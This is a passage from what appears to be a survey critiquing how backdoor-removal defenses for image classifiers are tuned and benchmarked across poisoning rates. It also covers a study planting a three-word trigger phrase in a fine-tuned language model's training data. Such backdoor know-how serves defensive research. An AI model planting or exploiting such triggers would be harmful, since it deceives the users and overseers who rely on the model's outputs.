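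In the same comparison, ABL flagged 1.07% of the clean images, and its detection rate for poisoned images was about nine percentage points lower than PIPD's. ABL must have isolated more than its default 1% of the data, since the false alarms alone come to about 1%. The comparison therefore tested ABL as a detector, at a different setting from the one Li and colleagues recommend for unlearning.

A defense that needs no estimate of the poisoning rate can still depend on it. Activation Clustering, for example, splits the features of each class into two groups and treats the smaller one as poisoned, which assumes that poisoned images are a minority of the class. If a dirty-label attack poisons 10% of CIFAR-10, 5,000 of the 9,500 images with the target label are poisoned, so even a perfect split would lead the defender to discard the clean ones.

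The detectors in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), a study of models trained on pairs of images and captions, also have a setting that depends on the poisoning rate. They compare each example with its k nearest neighbors to find unusually isolated ones. With the default k of 16, two of the detectors stayed fairly stable up to a poisoning rate of 5%. At 10%, a poisoned example's nearest neighbors are more likely to be poisoned too, so it no longer looks isolated. Raising k to 256 at that rate improved the results substantially. The paper calls a 10% rate unrealistic, which is plausible for very large datasets collected from the web.

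One score in that study, LID, reversed direction as the poisoning rate rose. Poisoned examples tended to score higher than clean ones at low rates, but at 10% the AUC was 0.0, so every poisoned example scored lower than every clean one. A defender who removed the highest-scoring examples would then have removed only clean data.

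## Pruning and distillation defenses tuned by looking at the attack

A defense that repairs a finished model doesn't need an estimate of the poisoning rate, but it does have a setting for how strongly to change the model. Too little change leaves the backdoor in place, and too much lowers clean accuracy. A defender can see the loss of accuracy but not whether the backdoor survives, so researchers can easily end up using the known attack to tune the setting.

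### What the settings control

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, introduced ANP. They found that small changes to a network's weights make a backdoored model misclassify clean images more often than a clean model does, and mostly as the target class. A neuron that is silent on clean images can become active if its weights and bias grow slightly. ANP looks for such neurons with a small set of clean images:

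1. Each neuron gets a mask m, a number between 0 (remove) and 1 (keep) that multiplies its weights. All masks start at 1.
2. At each step, ANP looks for the changes to weights and biases that raise the loss on clean images most. No change may exceed a relative size of ε.
3. ANP then adjusts the masks to lower

   α · L(masked network) + (1 − α) · L(masked network with the changes)

   where L is the classification loss. A small α puts more weight on resisting the changes, and a large one on clean accuracy.
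4. After 2,000 steps, ANP prunes every neuron whose mask is below a threshold.

CLP needs no images at all. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, start from the idea that a small trigger can flip a prediction only if some channels react strongly to small changes in the input. They give each channel a score σ, computed from its weights, that estimates how much the channel can amplify a change in its input. CLP prunes a channel if

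σ > μ + u · s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that layer. If the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation 0.2, u = 3 removes channels that score above 1.6, and u = 5 removes only those above 2.0.

The same u can have different effects in layers of different widths. In a layer with K channels, no score can be more than √(K − 1) standard deviations above the mean. For 64 channels the limit is 7.9, so a u of 8 or more never prunes a channel there, however abnormal it is.

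In NAD, the setting is β, the weight on matching the teacher's attention maps.

### How the original papers chose their values

| Defense | Setting | Value in the original tests | Same value for every attack? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ANP | Mask threshold, α and ε | 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 | Yes |
| CLP | u | 3 on CIFAR-10, 5 on Tiny ImageNet | Yes, within each dataset |
| NAD | β | Several | No |

Wu and Wang varied the ANP settings mainly on BadNets models. On a ResNet-18, attack success rate (ASR) stayed below 4% for α up to 0.6, and clean accuracy (CA) was at least 90% for α of 0.1 or more. On four architectures, every mask threshold between 0.2 and 0.5 gave high CA and low ASR. MobileNet-V2, the smallest of the four, needed an ε of 0.2 because the optimization didn't converge at 0.4. A defender could probably make that adjustment, since they know the architecture and can see on clean data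 that the optimization isn't converging. However, finding the good ranges for α and the threshold required measuring ASR.

Zheng and colleagues describe their threshold as the usual cutoff for outliers in a normal distribution. This may explain the 3, but they give no reason for the 5. When they plotted CA and ASR against u, the best value for BadNets on VGG-16 was about 9, which they say would not work on other architectures. They generally recommend a u between 3 and 4, which is below the value they used on Tiny ImageNet.

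Li and colleagues suggest choosing NAD's β without triggered images, by raising it until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level. Each backdoored model would reach that level at its own β, so using a different value for each attack doesn't by itself prove that they looked at ASR. But they offer the rule as practical advice and don't say they used it to choose the values in their main results.

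Those results don't seem to come from a common limit on CA loss. On CIFAR-10, NAD lowered CA by 2.1 points against Trojan and 4.5 points against BadNets. A common limit should have led to similar losses, unless Li and colleagues tried only a few widely spaced values of β. (Plain fine-tuning already lowered CA by 4.4 points on the BadNets model, so β can't account for much of that loss.) They conclude that NAD needs no exhaustive tuning, but they also report losing more than 50% of CA at a β of 50,000.

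### What the selection rule does to a result

Suppose a researcher tests a pruning defense at three settings against two attacks. In this invented example, CA is 93% without any defense.

| Setting | CA (%) | ASR, first attack (%) | ASR, second attack (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 92 | 90 | 95 |
| 2 | 91 | 4 | 70 |
| 3 | 88 | 1 | 3 |

The researcher could pick the mildest setting that brings ASR below 5% for each attack. That would be setting 2 for the first attack and setting 3 for the second, so the paper would report a mean ASR of 3.5%.

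A defender can't apply that rule, but can prune as hard as a two-point loss of CA allows. This picks setting 2 in both cases and gives a mean ASR of 37%. Every number in the grid is correct, and the tenfold difference comes entirely from how the setting is chosen.

A defender who accepts a five-point loss would use setting 3 throughout and get a mean ASR of 2%, with CA at 88%. The defense can therefore remove both backdoors, but it loses more clean accuracy than the attack-aware average of 89.5% CA suggests. The tolerated loss also has to be fixed before anyone looks at ASR, because a researcher who tries limits of two, three and five points and reports the best one is still tuning the defense on the attack.

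### A real grid in which clean accuracy misleads

The rule based on CA assumes that stronger pruning removes more of the backdoor. Wu and Wang published eight ANP runs in which this assumption fails. They varied only ε and the number of steps ANP uses to search for harmful changes. The attack was Blended on CIFAR-10, with a CA of 94.82% and an ASR of 100% before the defense.

| ε | Search steps | Neurons pruned | CA (%) | ASR (%) |
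| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 93.62 | 65.19 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 188 | 93.07 | 13.40 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 235 | 92.95 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 259 | 92.72 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 93.44 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 239 | 94.07 | 1.30 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 281 | 93.57 | 5.30 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 94.28 | 31.34 |

Limiting the loss of CA to two points rules out only the fourth row. Of the seven remaining rows, the last prunes the most neurons and has the highest CA. A defender would therefore choose it whether the goal was to prune the most neurons or to keep the most accuracy, and would get the second-worst ASR in the table.

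Wu and Wang explain that with a large ε and many steps, too many neurons look suspicious for ANP to identify the ones that carry the backdoor. The number of pruned neurons is then a poor measure of how much of the backdoor has been removed. Their default, in the fifth row, is ε = 0.4 with one step. They chose a single step for speed, and a defender could do so for the same reason. Speed doesn't explain choosing 0.4 over 0.1, because both take about 240 seconds with one step. CA is slightly better at 0.1, and only ASR differs clearly between the two.

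Wu and Wang nevertheless conclude that ANP isn't sensitive to its settings. This holds for their main sweeps, in which they varied one setting at a time from the defaults, but not for this table, where ASR runs from 0.46% to 65.19% while CA moves by less than two points.

### The BackdoorBench sweeps

In the 2024 edition of BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues varied one important setting for each of several defenses. They used PreAct-ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with BadNets and Blended backdoors, poisoning 5% of the whole training set.

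| Defense | How it works | Effect of changing the setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ABL | Unlearns isolated training images | Small |
| I-BAU | Unlearns image changes that mislead the model | Small |
| NAD | Matches a teacher's attention maps | Large loss of CA at high β, and Blended survives at low β |
| ANP | Prunes neurons | Large, on both ASR and CA |
| CLP | Prunes channels | Large, on both ASR and CA |
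| EP | Prunes neurons with unusual activation patterns | Large, on both ASR and CA |

According to Wu and colleagues, ABL and I-BAU are stable because both unlearn examples that they have either identified as poisoned or reconstructed. A pruning defense either keeps or removes each neuron, so moving the threshold slightly could plausibly have a large effect if many neurons are close to it.

A flat curve shows that the setting makes little difference under those conditions, but the defense may still fail. ABL, for example, failed on CIFAR-10 with VGG-19 at every loss floor that Wu and colleagues tried. The sweeps cover one architecture, one dataset and two attacks, and they vary one setting per defense. They are good evidence that NAD and the three pruning methods can be sensitive, but weaker evidence that ABL and I-BAU are safe to run without tuning.

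The sensitivity matters more because the right value may depend on the attack. In the same benchmark, ANP pruned 328 neurons from a model with a SIG backdoor at a poisoning rate of 5% and 466 at 10%. After pruning, the triggered images still formed a tight cluster in the network's feature space at 5% but had dispersed at 10%. ANP presumably missed part of the backdoor at the lower rate.

For CLP, the two groups disagree about the direction of the poisoning rate's effect. Wu and colleagues found that ASR after CLP mostly rose with the poisoning rate, and suggest that more neurons take part in the backdoor at higher rates. As with Spectral Signatures, though, ASR also rose without any defense. Zheng and colleagues kept u at 3 and write that the poisoning rate made little difference, except for the label-consistent attack, where ASR after CLP rose to about 10% as the rate fell to 1%. Their table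 shows the opposite order, but its labels are probably reversed, because the row marked 1% largely repeats the main results, which they obtained at 10%.

### Tuned baselines in the CLP paper

Zheng and colleagues tuned the older defenses more than their own, CLP. They used one u per dataset for CLP but adjusted the pruning rate of fine-pruning, the β of NAD and the threshold of ANP to get the best performance from each. If "best" took ASR into account, the baselines were tuned with information that CLP didn't use, and the comparison favored them.

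ANP still did worse than in its own paper. Both groups used a ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and 500 clean images.

| Attack | ASR after ANP, Wu and Wang (%) | ASR after ANP, Zheng and colleagues (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blended | 0.46 | 5.03 |
| Label-consistent | 3.98 | 11.76 |

Zheng and colleagues also report an ASR of 86.22% after ANP for a version of BadNets that shifts each class label to the next one. They write that ANP needs careful tuning for different attacks, whereas Wu and Wang say that choosing the settings is not difficult. The two groups trained their attacked models with different poisoning rates and recipes, so the gap may come from the models. It may also come from the search, because Zheng and colleagues mention adjusting only the threshold, though ε and α also matter. They don't list the values they tried.

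Their CIFAR-10 table also seems to contain a copying error. For three of the seven attacks (BadNets, WaNet and an attack with a different trigger for each input), NAD and ANP have the same CA and ASR to two decimal places. Methods this different are very unlikely to agree that closely three times. At least one defense's figures for those attacks must be suspect, so the comparison above leaves them out.

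### Settings borrowed from another attack

Researchers who propose an attack have little incentive to tune the defenses well, since a badly tuned defense makes their attack look stronger. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) introduced a backdoor that can make a model assign an image to any of the thousand classes in ImageNet-1K. The paper tested it against four defenses, using settings that Lukas and Kerschbaum had optimized in an earlier paper to remove a BadNets patch on the same dataset.

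Each defense got 1% of the clean training data, about 12,800 images, and had to stop before CA fell by more than two points. The table gives ASR in percent. The last column is for a simpler BadNets-style attack that uses a random patch for each class.

| Defense | New attack, 2,000 poisoned images | New attack, 8,000 poisoned images | Random patches, 8,000 poisoned images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
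| None | 80.1 | 95.7 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning | 70.3 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| Fine-pruning | 73.5 | 95.6 | 99.9 |
| Neural Cleanse | 70.1 | 95.4 | 98.0 |
| NAD | 73.9 | 95.3 | 99.9 |

It would be easy to read this as a failure of borrowed settings, but the last column speaks against that. The defenses did no better on random patches, which resemble the attack used for tuning, although a backdoor with a thousand targets is still different from one with a single target. Schneider and colleagues also tried new settings for fine-tuning and fine-pruning and found no significant improvement. They don't report the same check for NAD or Neural Cleanse. (Neural Cleanse looks for one unusual class, so it suits an attack on all classes badly at any setting.)

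The limit on CA probably mattered more than the tuning. The pruning rate from the earlier paper reduced CA by more than the two points allowed, so Schneider and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.1%. If that is a share of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, it amounts to half a channel, and fine-pruning was then hardly different from fine-tuning. They also found that the defenses became more effective, roughly linearly, as the allowed loss of CA increased. With a limit of five points, the same defenses would have had lower reported attack success rates.

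Borrowing settings is a good protocol because it tests a defense on a different attack from the one used to tune it. Readers need to know which attack was used for tuning, and Schneider and colleagues report this.

### Can a defender practice on simulated attacks?

Wu and Wang offer the best argument for tuning with ASR. A defender who doesn't know the attack can still train a model with a BadNets backdoor, measure ASR on it and find a good α. Wu and Wang did this, arrived at 0.2, and found that the same value worked on Blended. On this view, a researcher who tunes with ASR is only doing what a careful defender would do.

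The argument justifies using ASR only on the practice attacks. It is sound to that extent, because triggers such as the BadNets patch are public and training a CIFAR-10 model takes little compute. But a defense tuned on models with known backdoors is a supervised method, and its score on those models is a training score. The score that matters is the one on attacks not used for tuning.

In the invented grid, a defender who tunes on the first attack chooses setting 2, which leaves an ASR of 70% on the second. A defender who tunes on the second attack chooses setting 3, which leaves an ASR of 1% on the first. The mean ASR on the held-out attack is 35.5%, compared with 3.5% when the defender tunes and tests on the same attack.

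BadNets is a risky choice of practice attack because a setting just strong enough to stop it may be too weak to stop Blended, as with low values of β in NAD.

ANP holds up fairly well here. Wu and Wang published sweeps of α for BadNets, Blended and the label-consistent attack, and in all three ASR stayed low until α passed 0.5. They then used the same settings on SIG and two versions of an attack with input-specific triggers, and got ASRs of 0.28%, 0.88% and 0.86%. They don't say whether they fixed the settings before running these three, so this isn't quite a test on unseen attacks, but it is closer to one than most papers offer. However, they ran all six attacks on one architecture and one dataset, and the 86% that Zheng and colleagues report is for an attack outside the six.

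Simulating an attack is harder when the attacker can carry out the same named attack in many ways. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, inserted the same three-word phrase in 5% of the positive movie reviews used to fine-tune a small language model, leaving the labels correct. They varied only the phrase's position in the review, and used the same position in training and testing.

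| Position of the phrase | ASR (%) |
| --- | --- |
| End of the review | 99.2 |
| Start of the review | 93.2 |
| After the tenth word | 84.9 |
| Random | 63.8 |

Moving the phrase only at test time could have a larger effect. A model trained with the phrase at the end had an ASR of 35.2% when the phrase appeared at a random position. When only one of the phrase's three words was present, at the end, ASR was 20.9%, compared with 9.9% for a model fine-tuned without poisoning and tested with the full phrase. Raghuram and colleagues point out that in image classifiers, by contrast, part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor.

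These experiments measure attacks and don't test how well a defense setting carries over, but they do show how much a defender has to guess. A defender who tunes only on phrases at the end of a review faces a much stronger backdoor than one who tunes on phrases at random positions, and has no strong reason to expect the same setting to suit both.

### Looking for settings that work across attacks

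Authors can publish the range of settings that works for each attack instead of a single tuned number. Zheng and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between the point where ASR has dropped to a low level and the point where CA starts to fall. For Blended, any u from 3 to 5 gave similar results. The label-consistent attack had the narrowest range, although a u of 3 was still acceptable.

The defender has to choose one value without knowing which attack is present, so the ranges of values that work for different attacks need to overlap. Suppose an acceptable result in the invented grid is an ASR below 5% with a loss of at most two points of CA. Setting 2 then works for the first attack, but no setting works for the second, so tuning on simulated attacks couldn't find a setting that works for both.

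Differences between architectures are easier to deal with, because the defender can see which architecture the model has. Defenders could set u to 9 for VGG-16 and 3 for ResNet-18 if both values held across attacks. But Zheng and colleagues compared architectures only with BadNets, as did Wu and Wang for the ANP threshold, so neither paper tests whether the best value for an architecture stays the same when the attack changes.

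## Fine-tuning defenses outside the poisoning rates they were tested on

Plain fine-tuning is an attractive defense and a common baseline because the defender sets little more than a learning rate and a number of epochs, with no pruning threshold or distillation weight to choose. But it works much better against backdoors planted with many poisoned images than against those planted with few, and a test at one high poisoning rate doesn't show this difference.

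### Two simple repairs

An image classifier has a feature extractor φ, which computes an image's features φ(x), and a last layer with weights w, which turns those features into a score for each class. In plain fine-tuning, the defender trains both parts a little further on a small clean set. In last-layer tuning, also called linear probing, the defender freezes φ and trains only w.

The clean set contains no triggers, so training on it doesn't reinforce the link between the trigger and the target class, and the network may lose that link as its weights shift to fit the clean images. Last-layer tuning depends on triggered images having features unlike those of any real class. If they do, only the last layer connects those features to the target class, and changing that layer could break the link. With both methods, removing the link would be a side effect of training, because the loss on clean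 images doesn't penalize the link either.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, tested both repairs on ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. They used four attacks, BadNets, Blended, LC and SSBA (whose trigger differs from image to image), and poisoned 20%, 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.5% of the whole training set. For LC they stopped at 10%, the highest rate possible on CIFAR-10. They held back 2% of the training data, about 1,000 images, for the defender. They tried three learning rates for each repair and focused on results with a CA of around 92%, which a defender could also check.

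At poisoning rates of 10% and above, and at 5% for LC, last-layer tuning reduced ASR to below 5% for every attack and lowered CA by at most 2.5 points. It stopped working at lower rates. The table gives ASR in percent, and its last column is for Feature Shift Tuning (FST), the defense Min and colleagues developed in response.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | No defense | Last layer only | Plain fine-tuning | FST |
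| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 1% | 100 | 100 | 99.83 | 0.01 |
| BadNets | 0.5% | 100 | 100 | 99.07 | 0.02 |
| Blended | 1% | 98.12 | 98.98 | 82.36 | 0.19 |
| Blended | 0.5% | 92.46 | 93.72 | 75.99 | 0.06 |
| SSBA | 1% | 79.54 | 82.39 | 30.16 | 0.56 |
| SSBA | 0.5% | 50.20 | 51.67 | 12.69 | 0.04 |
| LC | 1% | 99.16 | 99.98 | 94.83 | 0.30 |
| LC | 0.5% | 100 | 100 | 99.96 | 1.71 |

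Last-layer tuning didn't lower ASR in any row. Plain fine-tuning had almost no effect on BadNets and little on LC. Min and colleagues write that both methods fail completely at low poisoning rates, but this overstates the failure on SSBA, where plain fine-tuning removed well over half of the backdoor's effect. They found the same general pattern with ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 and on GTSRB.

### Tangled features

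To explain the failures, Min and colleagues plotted the features of two Blended models with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional data to two dimensions. At a 10% poisoning rate, the triggered images formed a separate cluster. At 1%, they were mixed in with real images of the target class. If a triggered cat has nearly the same features as a real airplane, any last layer that recognizes airplanes will also classify the cat as one. The problem then lies in the feature extractor φ, which last-layer tuning doesn't change.

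The plots are weak evidence because they show only one attack and t-SNE can distort distances. In a more convincing experiment, Min and colleagues replaced the last layer's weights with random ones, froze them and trained only φ, so the features had to change to fit the new layer. Average ASR over the eight rows above fell from 89.9% to 15.1%, compared with 74.4% after plain fine-tuning, although LC at 1% stayed at 65%. CA dropped by almost three points. When they randomized the last layer but trained it along with φ, CA recovered to 93.6%, but average ASR was 52.6%.

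### Feature Shift Tuning

FST also starts from a random last layer. It then trains both parts to minimize

L(clean images) + α · ⟨w, w₀⟩, with ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖

where L is the classification loss and w₀ is the last layer of the backdoored model. The inner product ⟨w, w₀⟩ is large when the new layer points in the same direction as the old one, so the penalty pushes them apart. The features then have to move for the network to keep classifying clean images correctly. The condition on the length of w is necessary because training could otherwise lower the penalty without limit by making w longer in the opposite direction.

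Because w and w₀ have the same length, the penalty is α · ‖w₀‖² · cos(angle between w and w₀). The same α can therefore be mild in one network and strong in another, depending on the length of w₀, the old layer's weights.

Min and colleagues set α to 0.2 on CIFAR-10, 0.1 on GTSRB and 0.001 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where they used a pretrained transformer. They don't explain how they chose these values, but kept each one fixed across attacks and poisoning rates. FST reduced average ASR to 0.52% on CIFAR-10, 0.41% on GTSRB and 0.19% on Tiny ImageNet. At a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, ASR after FST was below 0.4% for BadNets, Blended, WaNet and SSBA.

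### Does FST avoid the faults of earlier defenses?

Min and colleagues criticize earlier work on fine-tuning for neglecting low poisoning rates, and pruning defenses for being sensitive to hyperparameters and architecture. The first criticism does not apply to their own defense, FST, which they tested at poisoning rates from 0.15% to 30%.

The evidence on hyperparameters is less complete. On CIFAR-10, ASR fell below 5% as α rose from 0 to 0.1 and stayed low at larger values, with little loss of CA. This check covers only BadNets and Blended, and it doesn't explain the 200-fold difference between the α values for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. A defender with a new dataset could raise α until CA starts to fall, but the paper doesn't test that rule. The penalty may hardly matter on CIFAR-100, where randomizing the last layer and training everything without the penalty gave an average ASR of 0.38%,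 compared with 0.34% for FST. Both lost about five points of CA.

FST was sensitive to architecture. It failed at first on VGG19-BN, whose classifier has more than one linear layer, and Min and colleagues fixed this by extending the penalty to all of them. A defender can see how many layers a network has, but the researchers discovered the need for this change by measuring ASR. Even with the fix, ASR on VGG19-BN averaged 6.18% and reached 45.44% for Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to keep triggered and clean features close together. Their conclusion that architecture doesn't influence FST is stronger than these results support.

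The FST paper's results for ANP, one of the older defenses, benefit from attack-aware tuning, since the paper tried thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 and reported results with low ASR. Its comparison with I-BAU, however, contains an arithmetic mistake. The table gives I-BAU an average ASR of 54.46% on CIFAR-10, but the 19 values in that column average 21.3%. With the correct average, FST's stated lead of 32 points over I-BAU on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB shrinks to about 16.

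### A second explanation

Wu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning works better at high poisoning rates. They gave the defender 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set and tested five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. ASR after fine-tuning first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. Fine-pruning, NAD and the repair version of Neural Cleanse, which all include fine-tuning, produced similar curves. The initial rise is unsurprising because ASR without a defense also mostly rises with the poisoning rate, but the later fall is harder to explain.

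They suggest that a heavily poisoned model fits clean data less well, so fine-tuning changes it more. In their LC models, accuracy on the tuning images before the defense was 99% at a 5% poisoning rate and 92% at 10%. The mechanism is plausible because fine-tuning barely changes a model that already classifies its tuning images confidently and correctly. If the model gives the correct class a probability p, the gradient of the usual classification loss with respect to that class's score is p − 1. The gradient is therefore −0.01 at p = 0.99 and −0.5 at p = 0.5.

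LC is a poor choice for this measurement, though, because the 10% rate alters every image of the target class, as it did in the benchmark's ABL result. Errors on that class alone could account for the entire drop from 99% to 92%. BadNets and Blended leave most images of the target class unaltered at the same rate, but Wu and colleagues don't report their corresponding accuracies.

In both explanations, fine-tuning fails at low poisoning rates because it changes the model too little. A random last layer raises the loss on clean images and forces larger changes, so both can also explain why it helps. Min and colleagues attribute the failure to where the triggered images lie among the features, whereas Wu and colleagues attribute it to how well the model already fits the clean images.

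Min and colleagues fine-tuned on images that the model had not seen in training, so the model's accuracy on them should be close to its test accuracy. For the Blended attack, test accuracy was 94.4% at a 10% poisoning rate and 95.1% at 1%. Fine-tuning worked at 10% and failed at 1% even though the fit was nearly the same, so a difference in fit can't be the whole explanation for Blended.

It may still matter when the clean images come from the training set. The benchmark's apparently did, since 99% is well above the model's usual test accuracy. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning worked poorly against the Blended attack when the defender used images from the model's own training data, and that it worked better with images the model had not seen.

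A better test would be to train BadNets and Blended models at several poisoning rates and fine-tune each one until its weights moved the same distance. If the failures at low poisoning rates disappeared, the size of the weight change would be the likely cause. If they remained, tangled features would be the better explanation. In Min and colleagues' experiments, larger learning rates helped only slightly against Blended and reduced clean accuracy too much, which weakly suggests tangling.

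### What a single high rate would have shown

At poisoning rates of 10% and above, Min and colleagues found that last-layer tuning gave lower ASR and higher CA than plain fine-tuning. A paper that tested only those rates would have recommended last-layer tuning as both more effective and needing less compute. But at 1% and 0.5%, last-layer tuning had the higher ASR, averaging 90.9% compared with 74.4% for plain fine-tuning.

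FST's advantage would also have been easy to miss at the 10% poisoning rate that Wei and colleagues use by default. The table shows their BadNets results with held-out clean images beside those of Min and colleagues at 1%.

| Defense | ASR at 10% (%) | CA at 10% (%) | ASR at 1% (%) | CA at 1% (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.90 | 88.72 | 99.83 | 92.12 |
| FST | 0.23 | 86.53 | 0.01 | 92.81 |

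At a 10% poisoning rate, plain fine-tuning has a slightly higher defense effectiveness rating (DER) than feature shift tuning (FST) because it keeps two more points of clean accuracy. At 1%, DER is 0.49 for plain fine-tuning and 0.99 for FST. The two groups used different networks and amounts of clean data, so their clean accuracies aren't directly comparable, but those differences are unlikely to explain why the attack success rate after plain fine-tuning jumps from 2% to almost 100%.

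Testing only a very low poisoning rate could also mislead. WaNet at 0.5% had an ASR of just 16.56% before any defense, so every method looks good against it. In the benchmark's curves, fine-tuning does worst at intermediate rates, where the backdoor works well but the poisoned share is too small for fine-tuning to remove it.

### Later tests of FST

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports much less favorable results for FST. It used the same architecture, dataset and 5% poisoning rate as one of the original tests, with default defense settings. The table gives ASR in percent. FT-SAM is fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for low-loss weights near other weights that also have low loss.

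| Attack | FST, original test | FST, 2025 rerun | Plain fine-tuning, 2025 | FT-SAM, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 0.00 | 13.10 | 43.96 | 2.84 |
| Blended | 3.07 | 100 | 99.61 | 1.73 |
| WaNet | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| LC | 0.68 | 13.11 | 88.52 | 1.91 |

The rerun gave the defender 1% of the training data instead of 2%. That probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because Min and colleagues had kept ASR below 2% overall with only 50 clean images. The attacked models also trained for 200 epochs in the 2025 rerun and 100 in the original study, and the triggers may have differed in strength. Both tables give a single value per setting, so chance could have contributed too.

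The ranking of FST and FT-SAM also reversed. Over the 12 existing attacks in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, average ASR was 5.4% after FT-SAM and 30.7% after FST. Min and colleagues had reported 22.1% for FT-SAM and 0.5% for FST on CIFAR-10. But they tested their own simplified version of FT-SAM because the original code wasn't public yet, so their baseline may have been weaker than the real method.

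*Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) reports results closer to the original ones for older attacks. FST reduced the ASR of all these attacks to single digits, but the paper's new attack still had an ASR of between 31% and 100%.

The source of the clean images also matters. When Wei and colleagues replaced held-out CIFAR-10 images with downsized ImageNet images, FST still kept the attack success rate of BadNets below 1%, but clean accuracy fell from 86.5% to about 78%. With plain fine-tuning, it fell further, from 88.7% to 76.4%. A defender who has to collect clean images from another source may therefore remove the backdoor but end up with a model too inaccurate to use.

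## Newer defenses and older baselines rerun under one protocol

Researchers who propose a new defense usually rerun older defenses themselves, as Min and colleagues did with FT-SAM, so the rankings they publish depend partly on how they ran those defenses. Several groups have tried to avoid this by running many defenses under one protocol.

### Three baselines in two papers

Li and colleagues tested plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning and MCR against BadNets on CIFAR-10, as did Wu and Wang. The table gives ASR, then CA, in percent. The ANP figures are averages of five runs.

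| | NAD paper | ANP paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | WRN-16-1 | ResNet-18 |
| Clean images given to the defender | 2,500 | 500 |
| No defense | 100 / 85.65 | 99.97 / 93.73 |
| Fine-tuning | 17.18 / 81.22 | 11.70 / 90.48 (learning rate 0.01) |
| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | not listed | 2.95 / 87.23 (learning rate 0.02) |
| Fine-pruning | 99.73 / 81.14 | 5.34 / 92.18 |
| MCR | 4.65 / 80.94 | 5.70 / 85.95 |
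| The paper's own defense | 4.77 / 81.17 | 0.45 / 90.20 |

MCR has nearly the same attack success rate (ASR) in the NAD and ANP papers, but the ASR after fine-pruning differs by 94 points. In the NAD paper, fine-pruning is by far the worst baseline. In the ANP paper, it has a lower ASR and higher clean accuracy than fine-tuning with the lower learning rate, and it keeps more clean accuracy than ANP itself.

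The amount of clean data can't explain this, because the defender in the ANP paper had only a fifth as much. The network probably explains much of the gap, since Li and colleagues blamed the narrow last layer of WRN-16-1, and ResNet-18 has a much wider one. But comparing the two papers doesn't isolate the network's effect, because their triggers, poisoning rates and pruning settings may also differ. The 5.34% also doesn't hold for every attack, since fine-pruning left Blended with an ASR of 65.39% on the same network with the same number of clean images.

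The learning rate also changes how far ANP appears to be ahead of fine-tuning. Over the six attacks in the ANP paper, average ASR after fine-tuning was 12.4% at the lower rate and 3.0% at the higher one, compared with 1.2% after ANP. The higher rate lowered clean accuracy by an average of 7.0 points, compared with 1.5 for ANP, so ANP was still clearly better overall. Wu and Wang published results for both rates. If they had published only one, readers would have seen an ASR gap of either 11.2 points or 1.8 points, depending on the rate.

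In later tests of fine-tuning against BadNets on CIFAR-10, ASR ranged from about 2% to almost 100%, and differences in the poisoning rate plausibly explain much of that range. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* reports 43.96%, far above Wu and Wang's figures, even though both tests used a ResNet-18 and 500 clean images. The poisoning rate, trigger, training recipe or fine-tuning settings could each explain the gap, but the published results don't separate their effects.

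A claimed improvement over a baseline can also leave the baseline's own score unclear. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, extended NAD by also matching the relations between attention maps. They claim in the abstract that their method reduces ASR by up to 94.85% compared with NAD, a figure that describes only the most favorable comparison. If this means percentage points, NAD left an ASR of at least 94.85% in that test, although its average in the original NAD paper was 7.22%. If it means a relative reduction, a drop from 10% to about 0.5% would be enough.

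### TrojanZoo and its trade-offs

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020; published 2022) built *TrojanZoo*, an open platform with eight attacks, 14 defenses, six datasets and five main network architectures. They complained that results could not be compared directly because researchers had tested attacks with different trigger shapes, sizes and transparencies, on different datasets and networks.

TrojanZoo describes a trigger with one formula:

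altered image = (1 − m)·[(1 − α)·x + α·p] + m·x

Here x is the original image, p is the trigger pattern, and m is 1 for pixels to keep and 0 for pixels to alter. The weight α sets how strongly the pattern shows. A solid patch has α = 1 and alters only a few pixels, while a faint overlay has a small α and alters all of them. Researchers can therefore give two attacks the same shape, size and transparency before comparing them.

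Pang and colleagues found that attacks with a lower attack success rate (ASR) tended to transfer better when someone reused the model for another task. Defenses that repair a model worked against a variety of attacks but significantly lowered clean accuracy, so ranking them by ASR alone would make them look better than they are. Most individual defenses were vulnerable to attackers who adapted to them.

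They also found that training a backdoored model from scratch often worked better for the attacker than altering a clean one. This affects comparisons between platforms, because TrojanZoo plants BadNets by retraining a clean model on triggered images, whereas Wu and colleagues trained every attacked model from scratch in the 2022 edition of BackdoorBench. A defense could score differently against "BadNets" on the two platforms even if neither contains a mistake.

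### How BackdoorBench counts its experiments

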